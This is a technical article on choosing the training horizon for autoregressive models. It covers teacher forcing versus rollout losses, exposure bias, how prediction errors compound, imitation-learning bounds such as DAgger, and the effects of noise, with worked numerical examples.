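# Training horizon in autoregressive models: how many steps ahead to train, and what it costs

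## One-step training, rollouts and the training horizon

An autoregressive model predicts the next item of a sequence from earlier ones, then uses its own prediction as input for the item after that. Weather models of this type predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours at a time, and language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Anyone who trains such a model has to choose a training horizon, which is how far ahead to score its predictions during training. With a horizon of one step, every prediction in training starts from true data, whereas a longer horizon has the model run on its own outputs, much as it will in use.

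People mostly choose the training horizon by habit. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, found that the common approaches either predict a single step or use a longer horizon without a rigorous justification.

### The rollout loss, by hand

Write $f(x,\theta)$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ that maps one state to the next. Applying it twice gives $f^2(x,\theta)=f(f(x,\theta),\theta)$, and applying it $k$ times gives $f^k(x,\theta)$. A run of this kind, in which each output becomes the next input, is a rollout. For a series of true states $x(0),\dots,x(M)$, the rollout loss with a training horizon of $K$ steps is

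$$L_K(\theta)=\frac{1}{M-K+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M-K}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|x(m+k)-f^k(x(m),\theta)\big\|^2 .$$

To compute this loss, we run the model for $K$ steps from each true state, square the error at every step, and average the squared errors. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues use the same loss, apart from which starting points they include. When $K=1$, the model takes only one step from each starting point, so its input is always a true state. This is called one-step training, or teacher forcing.

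A scalar linear system shows what changes with $K$. Let $x(t+1)=a\,x(t)$ with $a=2$, so the state doubles at every step, and let the model be $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$. The data are 1, 2, 4, 8. Suppose training has reached $\theta=1.5$.

For $K=1$ the model starts from 1, from 2 and from 4, and predicts 1.5, 3 and 6. The truth is 2, 4 and 8, so the errors are 0.5, 1 and 2, and

$$L_1 = \tfrac13(0.25+1+4)=1.75 .$$

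For $K=3$ the series has room for only one rollout, starting from 1. The model predicts 1.5, then $1.5\times1.5=2.25$, then 3.375. The errors are now 0.5, 1.75 and 4.625, and

$$L_3=\tfrac13(0.25+3.06+21.39)\approx 8.23 .$$

The parameter is equally wrong in both cases, but the loss over the longer horizon is almost five times as large, because the second and third predictions each start from a prediction that is already too low. Both losses are zero at $\theta=2$. When the data are exact and the model can represent the system, the choice of $K$ does not change the best parameter.

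The two losses no longer agree once the data contain an error. If the last reading is 7 instead of 8, the one-step loss has its minimum at $\theta=38/21\approx1.81$ and the three-step loss at $\theta\approx1.92$. In the one-step loss, the bad reading implies a growth factor of $7/4=1.75$ over a single step. In the three-step loss, it implies a factor of 7 over three steps, or about 1.91 per step. Each value of $\theta$ does worse than the other on the loss it wasn't fitted to: 1.81 gives $L_1\approx0.08$ and $L_3\approx0.57$, while 1.92 gives $L_1\approx0.17$ and $L_3\approx0.04$.

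Here the longer horizon gives a fit closer to the true value of 2, but that depends on which reading contains the error. If the error is in the first reading instead, so that the data are 1.5, 2, 4, 8, the one-step fit is 1.93 and the three-step fit is about 1.73, because the only rollout now starts from that reading.

### Horizon, history and step size

The evaluation horizon is how far ahead someone tests or uses the finished model. It can be shorter or longer than the training horizon, and it affects which training method looks better. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction of a learned dynamics model for robots, compared rollout training with teacher forcing on four held-out trajectories of 400 steps each. Teacher forcing did better at an evaluation horizon of one step, but the advantage of rollout training then grew steadily with the evaluation horizon, up to the longest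 one compared, 368 steps.

$K$ counts applications of the model, so the time it covers depends on the size of the time step. A training horizon of 24 hours is $K=4$ for a weather model with six-hour steps and $K=24$ for one with one-hour steps. For this reason, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues usually state the horizon as $T$, in the system's units of time, and use $K$ for the number of steps needed to cover it.

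The length of the input history, meaning how many past states the model receives, is a separate choice from the training horizon. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, built a case where history matters and the horizon hardly does. A point circles a centre at a fixed rate, with a little noise, and the model receives only one of its two coordinates. That coordinate can have the same value whether the point is on its way up or down, so the current value alone isn't enough to predict the next one. A model given only the current value had a mean squared error of 0.778 at sixteen steps. Giving the model the last eight values reduced the error to 0.056, with only one-step training.

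### Three objectives

Forecasting several steps ahead involves more choices than $K$. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches for linear systems. The first fits a one-step model with a one-step loss and then rolls it out. The second also uses a one-step model but fits it with the rollout loss. The third, direct multi-step prediction, fits a separate predictor for each distance. Each predictor takes true data as its input, so no predictions are fed back.

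On the series 1, 2, 4, 7 the direct approach needs three multipliers in place of one. Fitted by least squares on every pair that the series offers, they are 1.81 for one step, 3.6 for two and 7 for three. Starting from the state 1, the three objectives then give these forecasts:

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step loss, then rollout | 1.81 | 3.27 | 5.93 |
| Rollout loss, K = 3 | 1.92 | 3.70 | 7.11 |
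| Direct prediction | 1.81 | 3.60 | 7.00 |
| Data | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| True system | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the later forecasts are powers of the first. In the direct row, each forecast is fitted separately, so the forecasts can follow the data more closely. But the three-step multiplier is fitted to a single pair of numbers, so it reproduces the bad reading exactly. More generally, Somalwar and colleagues note that the number of parameters in a direct predictor grows with the horizon, so it may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

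Direct prediction changes the form of the model, not the training horizon. *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026) separates the two by allowing both a direct and a recursive predictor to train on the full horizon. The paper proves that, within its class of models, removing the link between steps cannot raise the lowest achievable multi-step squared error, but the proof does not address how much data is needed to find the best fit.

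Some designs combine direct prediction at several lead times with rollouts. *From Short Histories to Long Futures* (2026) trains a graph neural network (a network that operates on points joined by links) to predict the change from an anchor time $t$ to several later times $t+h$. To predict beyond its longest lead time, the model still has to use its own output as input, but fewer times than a one-step model would.

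### Where the terms come from

Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, named teacher forcing, though they described the technique as already in frequent use. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself at each step. Teacher forcing replaces a unit's actual output with its target, wherever the data supply one, before the computation continues. Pearlmutter (1990), in *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained that the technique is called teacher forcing because the teacher forces the output units into the correct state as the network runs. Training measures the error just before the forcing, since there would be none afterwards.

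Pearlmutter also identified when teacher forcing amounts to one-step training. If the only feedback in a network runs from its outputs to its inputs, replacing the outputs with their targets cuts every loop, and ordinary backpropagation through a single step suffices. This is true of the models $f(x,\theta)$ above. In a recurrent network with hidden units, no target replaces the internal state, so gradients still have to travel back through it.

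Pearlmutter relays Williams and Zipser's report that teacher forcing radically cut their training time. But the correct previous output is no longer available once the model is in use. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes the consequence for networks that generate captions and other sequences. An early mistake becomes an input and may take the model into a region that training never covered, where further mistakes follow quickly. The paper's remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes true and generated tokens during training. A few months later, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015, usually cited as 2016) called the mismatch between training and use "exposure bias", which it defined as arising when a model is exposed only to the data distribution during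 training and never to its own predictions.

Neither group presented the observation as new. Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already seen it, and both papers cite SEARN, a 2009 algorithm that trains a model on sequences of its own decisions.

The doubling example cannot properly show exposure bias, because a single number $\theta$ determines the model's behaviour everywhere. But if a neural network's training states all lie between 1 and 8, the data don't directly constrain its output at 12, and a rollout that overshoots to 12 depends on whatever the network happens to do there. Exposure bias is still a standard reason for choosing $K$ above 1. *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction* (2026), on the internal states of batteries, gives it as the reason for training on rollouts, and chooses $K=10$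 to balance stable long forecasts against the amount of computation.

Not all the error in a long forecast comes from exposure bias. In a system with random disturbances, errors grow along the rollout even if the model is exactly right.

### Gradients, Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

Most of these models learn by gradient descent, which uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. This is easy to compute for one step, where the prediction is $\theta x(0)$ and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $x(0)$. In a rollout, the model applies the same parameter repeatedly, and each application changes the input to the next.

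Backpropagation through time is the standard way to keep track of this. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, illustrated the chain rule behind it with two equations, $z_2=4z_1$ and $z_3=3z_1+5z_2$. Raising $z_1$ by 1 raises $z_3$ by 3 if $z_2$ is held fixed, but by $3+5\times4=23$ if $z_2$ is allowed to respond. Training needs the second figure. For a rollout, the method treats the $K$ applications of the model as a chain of copies with shared parameters, works backwards from the errors, and adds up each parameter's effect across all the copies.

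In the running example with $x(0)=1$ and $\theta=1.5$, the third prediction is $\theta^3$. Its derivative is $3\theta^2=6.75$, and each of the three uses of $\theta$ contributes 2.25. A common shortcut, the stopped gradient, treats the second prediction as fixed data and keeps only the 2.25 from the last use. The full calculation is demanding for large models. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), which argues for direct prediction instead, says that memory use grows with $K$ and that gradients vanish or explode over many sequential applications.

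Whether they vanish or explode depends on how each step passes on a small change in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that records this. Take an object whose position grows by its velocity at each step, while its velocity falls to 0.9 of its former value:

$$\begin{pmatrix}p'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p\\v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update is linear, so its matrix is the Jacobian. The second column gives the effect of the current velocity on the next state. Increasing that velocity by 0.1 increases the next position by 0.1 and the next velocity by 0.09. The Jacobian over several steps is the product of the one-step Jacobians. For the model $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$, the one-step Jacobian is $\theta$, so after $K$ steps a change in the starting state is multiplied by $\theta^K$.

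The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average exponential rate of this stretching along a trajectory. Two states a small distance $d$ apart are roughly $e^{\lambda t}d$ apart after a time $t$, as long as the gap remains small. For example, repeatedly doubling a number and dropping its whole part (so that 0.7 goes to 1.4 and then to 0.4) is a chaotic system with $\lambda=\ln 2\approx0.69$ per step. A gap of 0.0001 grows to about 0.1 after ten steps, although the numbers stay between 0 and 1. The Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$, the time a small gap takes to grow by a factor of $e\approx2.72$, and here it is about 1.44 steps. If each step halved the number instead, the exponent would be $-0.69$ and gaps would shrink.

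### Why the choice of horizon is not obvious

There are good arguments for both one-step training and long rollouts. One-step training takes little compute and is sometimes enough. Wang and colleagues fitted a noisy version of the scalar system with $a=0.9$, using a one-step loss and then an eight-step rollout. The estimates of $a$ were 0.9001 and 0.8930, and the two models' errors at sixteen steps were 5.100 and 5.101. But that model had exactly the right form, and few models of the atmosphere or of an ecosystem do. A misspecified model (one whose form or inputs cannot represent the true process) has to get something wrong, and the training horizon influences which errors remain after fitting.

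The case for matching $K$ to the evaluation horizon is that the loss then measures what the user cares about, but gradient descent may not be able to minimise that loss. With data from the doubling system, $L_1$ is a parabola in $\theta$, so it has one minimum and its slope changes at a constant rate. $L_{50}$ contains the term $\theta^{100}$. After fifty steps from $x(0)=1$, the model predicts about 0.005 if $\theta=0.9$ and about 117 if $\theta=1.1$, when the correct value is roughly $10^{15}$. The loss is therefore nearly flat in relative terms between these two values of $\theta$, but extremely steep close to the solution, $\theta=2$.

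Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues argue that, in the systems they study, a longer training horizon leads to minima that work better across forecast distances but also makes the loss rise and fall more often between the starting parameters and those minima. In their experiments, forecast error first fell and then rose as the training horizon grew, and it was rarely lowest at the evaluation horizon, the distance the user wants to forecast. A theory of the training horizon needs to explain where the error is lowest and why that point so often lies away from both $K=1$ and the evaluation horizon.

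## How prediction errors grow over a rollout

The error at any step of a rollout has two parts: the earlier error, as changed by passing through the model once more, and a new error. Let $g$ be the true system, so that $x(k+1)=g(x(k))$, and let $\hat x(k)$ be the model's prediction after $k$ steps from a correct starting state. The error is $e_k=\hat x(k)-x(k)$. Adding and subtracting $f(x(k))$, the output the model would have given from the true state, we get

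$$e_{k+1}=\big[f(\hat x(k))-f(x(k))\big]+\big[f(x(k))-g(x(k))\big]\approx J_k\,e_k+\delta_k .$$

Here $J_k$ is the model's Jacobian at $x(k)$, and $\delta_k$ is the model's error after one step starting from the true state, which teacher forcing measures. The formula is exact for linear models and a good approximation for nonlinear models while $e_k$ is small.

Since $e_0=0$, the first errors are $e_1=\delta_0$, then $e_2=J_1\delta_0+\delta_1$, then $e_3=J_2J_1\delta_0+J_2\delta_1+\delta_2$. After $K$ steps,

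$$e_K=\delta_{K-1}+\sum_{j=0}^{K-2}J_{K-1}J_{K-2}\cdots J_{j+1}\,\delta_j .$$

The final error is therefore a sum of one-step errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps that came after it.

### A scalar example over fifty steps

Suppose the state is a single number, the Jacobian is a constant $a$, and the model adds a new error of 0.01 at every step. After $K$ steps, the total error is $0.01\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{K-1})$.

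| | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| a = 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

All three models have the same error in a one-step test. With $a=0.9$, each error shrinks at every later step, and the total can never exceed $0.01/(1-0.9)=0.1$. With $a=1.1$, errors grow, and those from the first ten steps make up 62% of the total at step fifty. Halving the one-step error halves every entry in the table, but with $a=1.1$ the total still reaches a given level only about seven steps later.

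The table's figures apply when all the new errors have the same sign. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the typical errors after fifty steps are about 0.02, 0.07 and 2.6 in the three cases.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for systems with many variables. If the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$, and one step of the true system multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$ (the Lipschitz constant), then the error after $k$ steps is at most $\epsilon(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the growth over $H$ steps as roughly $\epsilon L^{H}/(L-1)$.

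Such bounds can be extremely loose. For the moving object in the previous section, whose velocity falls to 0.9 of its value at each step, $L$ is about 1.58. A model that makes a velocity error of 0.01 at every step has a position error of 4.0 after fifty steps, while the bound is about 130 million. The bound is so large because it multiplies the accumulated error by 1.58 at every step, though no error in this system keeps growing by that factor.

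### Chaotic systems

In most chaotic systems, the Jacobian varies from step to step, shrinking errors at some steps and stretching them at others. On average, a small error made at step $j$ grows by a factor of roughly $e^{\lambda(K-j)}$ by step $K$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent.

If a model of the chaotic doubling system in the previous section adds an error of 0.0001 at each step, the formula gives a total error of about $0.0001\,(2^k-1)$ after $k$ steps. This is 0.003 after five steps and 3.3 after fifteen, but two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. By the fifteenth step the error has saturated, and the forecast is about as far from the truth as a number drawn at random.

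Until the error saturates, each tenfold reduction in one-step error lengthens the time the rollout takes to reach a given error by $\ln 10/\lambda$. This is 2.3 Lyapunov times, or 3.3 steps here.

After the error saturates, the rollout is less accurate than always predicting the average. For values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, two unrelated values have a mean squared difference of 1/6, while always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12.

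### Amplification and unfamiliar inputs

Adding and subtracting $g(\hat x(k))$ instead of $f(x(k))$ divides the same error differently:

$$e_{k+1}=\big[g(\hat x(k))-g(x(k))\big]+\big[f(\hat x(k))-g(\hat x(k))\big].$$

The first bracket is how far the true system separates two nearby states, so even a perfect model has this error if its starting state is slightly wrong. The second bracket is the model's error at the state its own rollout has reached, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The bound in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* uses this second division, so its $\epsilon$ has to hold at every state the rollouts visit, not just on recorded data.

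Unfamiliar inputs can make errors grow even in a stable system. Suppose the true factor is 0.9, and each step adds a new error of 0.01 plus 0.15 times the current error, because the model is less accurate away from familiar states. If all the errors have the same sign, the recursion is $e_{k+1}=0.9e_k+0.15e_k+0.01$. The effective factor is now 1.05, and the error after fifty steps is 2.1, compared with 0.1 if each step added only 0.01. A one-step test from true states would still measure an error of 0.01.

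A longer training horizon can reduce the 0.15 due to unfamiliar inputs, because the rollout loss includes predictions made from the model's own outputs. It cannot change the system's own factor of 0.9. If that factor were 1.1, the error after fifty steps would be 11.6 even with no effect from unfamiliar inputs, and training could lower it only by making the one-step errors smaller or making them cancel.

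The inputs become unfamiliar quickly in practice. Even after one step, a classifier can distinguish a weather model's forecasts from real states. Broader training data can help without changing the horizon. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations used to train robot policies, on the grounds that more data covers more of the states a learned policy reaches. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, compounding errors played a significant part only with 100 demonstrations, the smallest number tested.

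### Measurements in learned dynamics models

The scalar example implies that the system's own stability should largely determine whether errors compound. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested this in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, using a three-variable linear system whose amplification factor they could set. They trained neural networks to predict a single step and then rolled them out. For factors clearly below 1, the error soon levelled off. The forecasts deteriorated quickly as the factor approached 1, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot.

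Other properties mattered less. More noise in the system raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Going from 3 variables to as many as 81 had little effect on the growth, unless the larger system also stretched gaps more. Lambert and colleagues also measured one-step errors from true states throughout each trajectory. These errors did not grow over time in the linear system, and in the simulated robot tasks they fell as the controllers steadied the robots. The growth in the rollouts therefore can't be due to later states being harder to predict.

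An error that stops growing can still be large. On the linear system, a baseline that always predicted zero did about as well as the networks. Much of the error there came from random control inputs. Their effect changed with every trajectory, so no model could have learned it, and removing the inputs improved accuracy about a hundredfold. In many of the simulated tasks the error also levelled off, but mostly after the predictions had become useless for control.

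More recent work reports that errors grow more slowly with different model designs. *SkyJEPA* (2026) forecasts the flight of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) by feeding back a latent state, a learned representation, instead of the physical state. Over long horizons, its rollouts stayed closer to its teacher-forced predictions than those of a model that fed back the physical state, and they added less new error at each step.

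Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained control agents on rollouts that routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps, although such rollouts are usually kept short. They trained an ensemble of models and ended a rollout when the models disagreed too much, so its length depended on the states it entered. They also normalised the activations inside each network to limit compounding errors. The agents performed about as well as leading methods on 33 datasets. This is good evidence that long rollouts can be useful, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the benchmark measures how well the agents perform and not how accurate the forecasts are.

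*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds that several remedies for growing prediction errors help, but none eliminates the problem. It describes the problem as especially severe where the dynamics change abruptly, such as when a robot touches an object.

### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Imitation learning has the most developed theory of compounding errors. In imitation learning, a program copies an expert to learn a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the policy to the expert's recorded actions. This is one-step training because every input is a state the expert reached.

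Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of such a policy can grow with the square of the task's length. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, then the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\epsilon$. About $T\epsilon$ disagreements are expected along the expert's path, and after any of them the policy may be in unfamiliar states and incur the maximum cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$.

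With $a=1$, the total error in the recursion also grows quadratically. The error after $k$ steps is $k\epsilon$, and summing this over the $T$ steps of the task gives about $T^2\epsilon/2$. The bound cannot grow exponentially because the cost of each step is at most 1.

The bound assumes nothing about whether mistakes can be undone, and in the worst case the growth really is quadratic. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, relay a formula from 2006 for a sequence predictor with an error rate of $\epsilon$ when its input is correct. Running on its own outputs, it makes an expected

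$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

mistakes. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=50$ this comes to 9.4, compared with 0.5 when the inputs are always correct. A string of zeros in which the predictor copies the previous symbol, with a 1% chance of flipping it, produces exactly this formula. After one flip every later symbol is wrong, until another flip happens to put it right.

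The same paper introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which trains on the states that the learned policy visits:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own trajectories.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The final policy is the one that does best in validation. If a policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it visits, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $T$, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

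With $\epsilon=0.01$, $T=50$ and $u=1$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 25 under the quadratic bound. But DAgger's $\epsilon$ is measured over a broader set of states than the quadratic bound's, and a limited policy may make more mistakes on them. The full guarantee also requires a suitably convex loss, a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, and an expert who can answer questions about arbitrary states.

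Forecasting from recorded data has no such expert, because the records do not show what the atmosphere would have done next from a state the model predicted. The rollout loss trains the model on states it reached itself, but the target is still what followed the true state, so DAgger's guarantee does not carry over. It would carry over more directly if a simulator could supply the correct next state.

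### When the horizon drops out

The quadratic bound holds $\epsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows, as does the familiar argument that a text of $n$ tokens is error-free with probability $(1-e)^n$. But longer demonstrations also contain more training examples. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, took this into account and obtained a bound without $T$. They fit the policy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action, which is also the standard loss for language models. For $n$ demonstrations by a deterministic expert, the reward lost relative to the expert is at most

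$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the loss is at most 1.4% of $R$, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof counts whole trajectories instead of steps. The policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is in control. Expert data are therefore enough to estimate that probability. If a policy disagrees with the expert in one trajectory out of a hundred, a few hundred demonstrations will probably include a disagreement, however long each demonstration is.

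This requires the expert to be among the candidate policies and $|\Pi|$ not to grow with the number of steps $T$, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. The total reward $R$ must also stay bounded. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound is linear in $T$. If the expert is also randomised, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$, even for methods that query the expert during training.

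In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps had little effect on how much reward the imitator lost when controlling a simulated walking figure, and slightly helped it when playing the Atari game Beamrider. Longer sequences did make the imitator worse at closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

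This argument does not cover forecasts of physical quantities, because a real-valued prediction is almost never exactly right, so the first disagreement comes at step one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable both alone and under the expert's control. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well will destabilise one of them. As in the example with the factor of 1.05, the growth comes from the learner's response to its own errors.

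They also simulated a system of this type. Errors compounded badly under ordinary behaviour cloning. Applying no control gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller ones in the end. Executing several predicted actions before observing the state again reduced the compounding. In theory, demonstrations that are spread out enough around the expert's path also reduce it. The exponential result is a worst case, since the walking figure above also has continuous actions and its imitator did not get worse as rollouts got longer.

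### When no candidate is exactly right

If the model is misspecified, error can grow with the horizon even with discrete tokens. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared the model that one-step training selects with the best model in the class. They used the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of true and generated sequences, which runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). For sequences of $T$ tokens, the distance for the selected model can be about $T$ times that for the best model. They proved that every loss that sums separate scores for each token has this weakness. Another estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute.

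One-step training can select the wrong model. Suppose that 1% of texts are of a rare kind and every text has 1,000 tokens. Model A predicts ordinary texts perfectly, but on the rare kind its log loss exceeds the minimum by 1 per token. Model B's log loss exceeds the minimum by 0.005 per token on every text. The average excess per text is 10 for A and 5 for B, so one-step training selects B. But A's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is at most 0.02, because A is wrong about only 1% of texts, whereas B's small errors add up to a squared distance of about 1.4.

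*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by measuring error with the KL divergence. This is the average excess log loss, so B also scores better on it. For whole sequences, it equals the sum of the one-step divergences on true histories, so teacher forcing already minimises the sequence-level divergence. The paper proves that the learned model's divergence is at most a constant factor above the best in the class, plus a term for limited data, and that the factor does not depend on $T$. The data term grows in proportion to $T/n$ for $n$ training sequences, and the paper shows that this growth is unavoidable.

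Their earlier workshop abstract, *Autoregressive Learning under Joint KL Analysis*, gave a larger lower bound, of order $T^2$, for any method that must choose a model from the given class. The 2026 version limits this bound to classes in which choosing a predictor for one step restricts the choice at other steps, and it excludes the standard case in which all steps share one predictor.

Even with a constant factor, the error can grow with the length of the sequence, because the best available divergence usually does. If the best model has a divergence of 0.01 per step, the total is 0.5 over 50 steps. By a standard inequality that Xu and colleagues use, the average score of generated sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then be at most $\sqrt{0.5/2}=0.5$ below that of real ones. Over 200 steps, the divergence is 2 and the limit is 1, which is already the largest difference possible on that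 scale.

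## When a longer horizon yields a better model, given perfect optimisation

Suppose gradient descent could always find the lowest point of a loss. The best training horizon would then be the one whose loss has the best model at its lowest point. That model can still have errors. The part of the error due to limited data is called variance, and it shrinks as more data are added. The rest is bias, which remains even with unlimited data, because the model cannot represent the process or because the loss is lowest at the wrong parameters.

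For linear systems, Somalwar and colleagues work out both parts for the one-step loss, the rollout loss and direct prediction. They train the last two on the same number of steps as they use for evaluation. How the three rank depends on whether the model receives the full state.

### Full observation favours the one-step loss

In the scalar system $x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+w(t)$, $|a|<1$, $w$ is an independent Gaussian disturbance, and the model receives $x$ exactly. With unlimited data, all three methods find the right coefficients, so none has asymptotic bias. With $N$ observations, each has some error beyond what the disturbances make unavoidable. Somalwar and colleagues prove (Proposition II.4) that in large samples this excess error falls as $1/N$ for all three methods, and is smallest for the one-step loss and largest for direct prediction.

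The first half of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on how precisely a parameter can be estimated from given data. With Gaussian disturbances, one-step least squares reaches that limit in large samples. The rollout loss estimates the same parameters from the same data, so it can at best match that precision. It usually does worse because its later errors mix several disturbances. The error at step two, for example, contains a new disturbance plus the one already counted at step one.

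Direct prediction loses more because it estimates $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on separately. The second half of the proof shows that linking them, as the rollout loss does, removes some of the variance.

For the scalar system, the formulas in the paper reduce to something simple. In units of the disturbance variance, the excess error of a $k$-step forecast is about

$$\frac{k^2a^{2(k-1)}}{N}\ \text{ for the one-step loss,}\qquad \frac{1+3a^2+5a^4+\dots+(2k-1)a^{2(k-1)}}{N}\ \text{ for direct prediction.}$$

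The two agree at $a=1$, since the first $k$ odd numbers add up to $k^2$. They can differ widely when $a<1$. The next table gives the excess error as a multiple of that from the one-step loss.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step forecast, rollout loss with K = 2 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| Two-step forecast, direct prediction | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| Five-step forecast, direct prediction | 22.6 | 1.33 |

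The factor of 22.6 makes little difference to the total error. With $a=0.5$ and 100 observations, direct prediction adds about 1.7% to the unavoidable five-step error, and the one-step loss adds about 0.1%. With $a=0.9$, the figures are 4.2% and 3.1%. The one-step loss gives a lower error in both cases, by between 1% and 2% of the total.

Somalwar and colleagues checked the ranking on a system with two variables and a control input. At each step, the first variable keeps a fraction $a$ of its value and has the second variable's value added to it, while the second keeps 0.75 of its own. They trained and tested over five steps, with $a$ at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and averaged over 2,500 simulated datasets. For every $a$, the one-step loss had the lowest excess error and direct prediction had the highest, and the errors converged to the predicted values. Unlike in the scalar system, the gap did not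 close as $a$ rose, because the second variable's factor stayed at 0.75.

This ranking assumes that all the randomness enters the system itself. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, study a system that has no disturbances but whose later states the observer measures with error. Each rollout starts from a known state $s$. A reading two steps ahead is then no noisier than a reading one step ahead, and it depends on $\theta^2$, which can be more sensitive than $\theta$ to a change in $\theta$. If the measurement error has variance $\sigma^2$, an estimate of $\theta$ from the first reading alone has variance $\sigma^2/s^2$, and one from the second alone has variance of approximately $\sigma^2/(4\theta^2s^2)$, which is smaller whenever $\theta$ exceeds one half.

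The same calculation for a reading $k$ steps ahead gives $\sigma^2/(k^2\theta^{2(k-1)}s^2)$. For $\theta=0.9$, this is lowest nine or ten steps ahead, at about a fifteenth of the one-step figure. Further ahead, too little of the starting value remains for the reading to be informative. The best horizon can therefore be an intermediate one, even with perfect optimisation.

The approximation holds only for small errors. In simulations, Benechehab and colleagues found that the estimate from the second reading alone became badly biased as the noise grew. Giving both readings equal weight reduced the variance without noticeable bias. On simulated control tasks, their multi-step loss helped most when the observations were noisy.

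### A process seen through noise

The model's input is usually noisy as well. Suppose the state follows $x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+w(t)$, but the model receives only $y(t)=x(t)+v(t)$, where $v$ is measurement noise and $x$ accounts for 80% of the variance of $y$. The model predicts the next reading as $\theta$ times the current one.

The noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the next, so only the signal links them. The best coefficient for a forecast $k$ steps ahead is therefore $0.8\times0.9^k$, which is 0.72 for one step and 0.47 for five. One-step training finds $\theta=0.72$, however much data it has, so a five-step rollout multiplies the reading by $0.72^5\approx0.19$ instead of 0.47. The factor of 0.8 corrects for noise in the starting reading and should apply only once, but the rollout applies it at every step.

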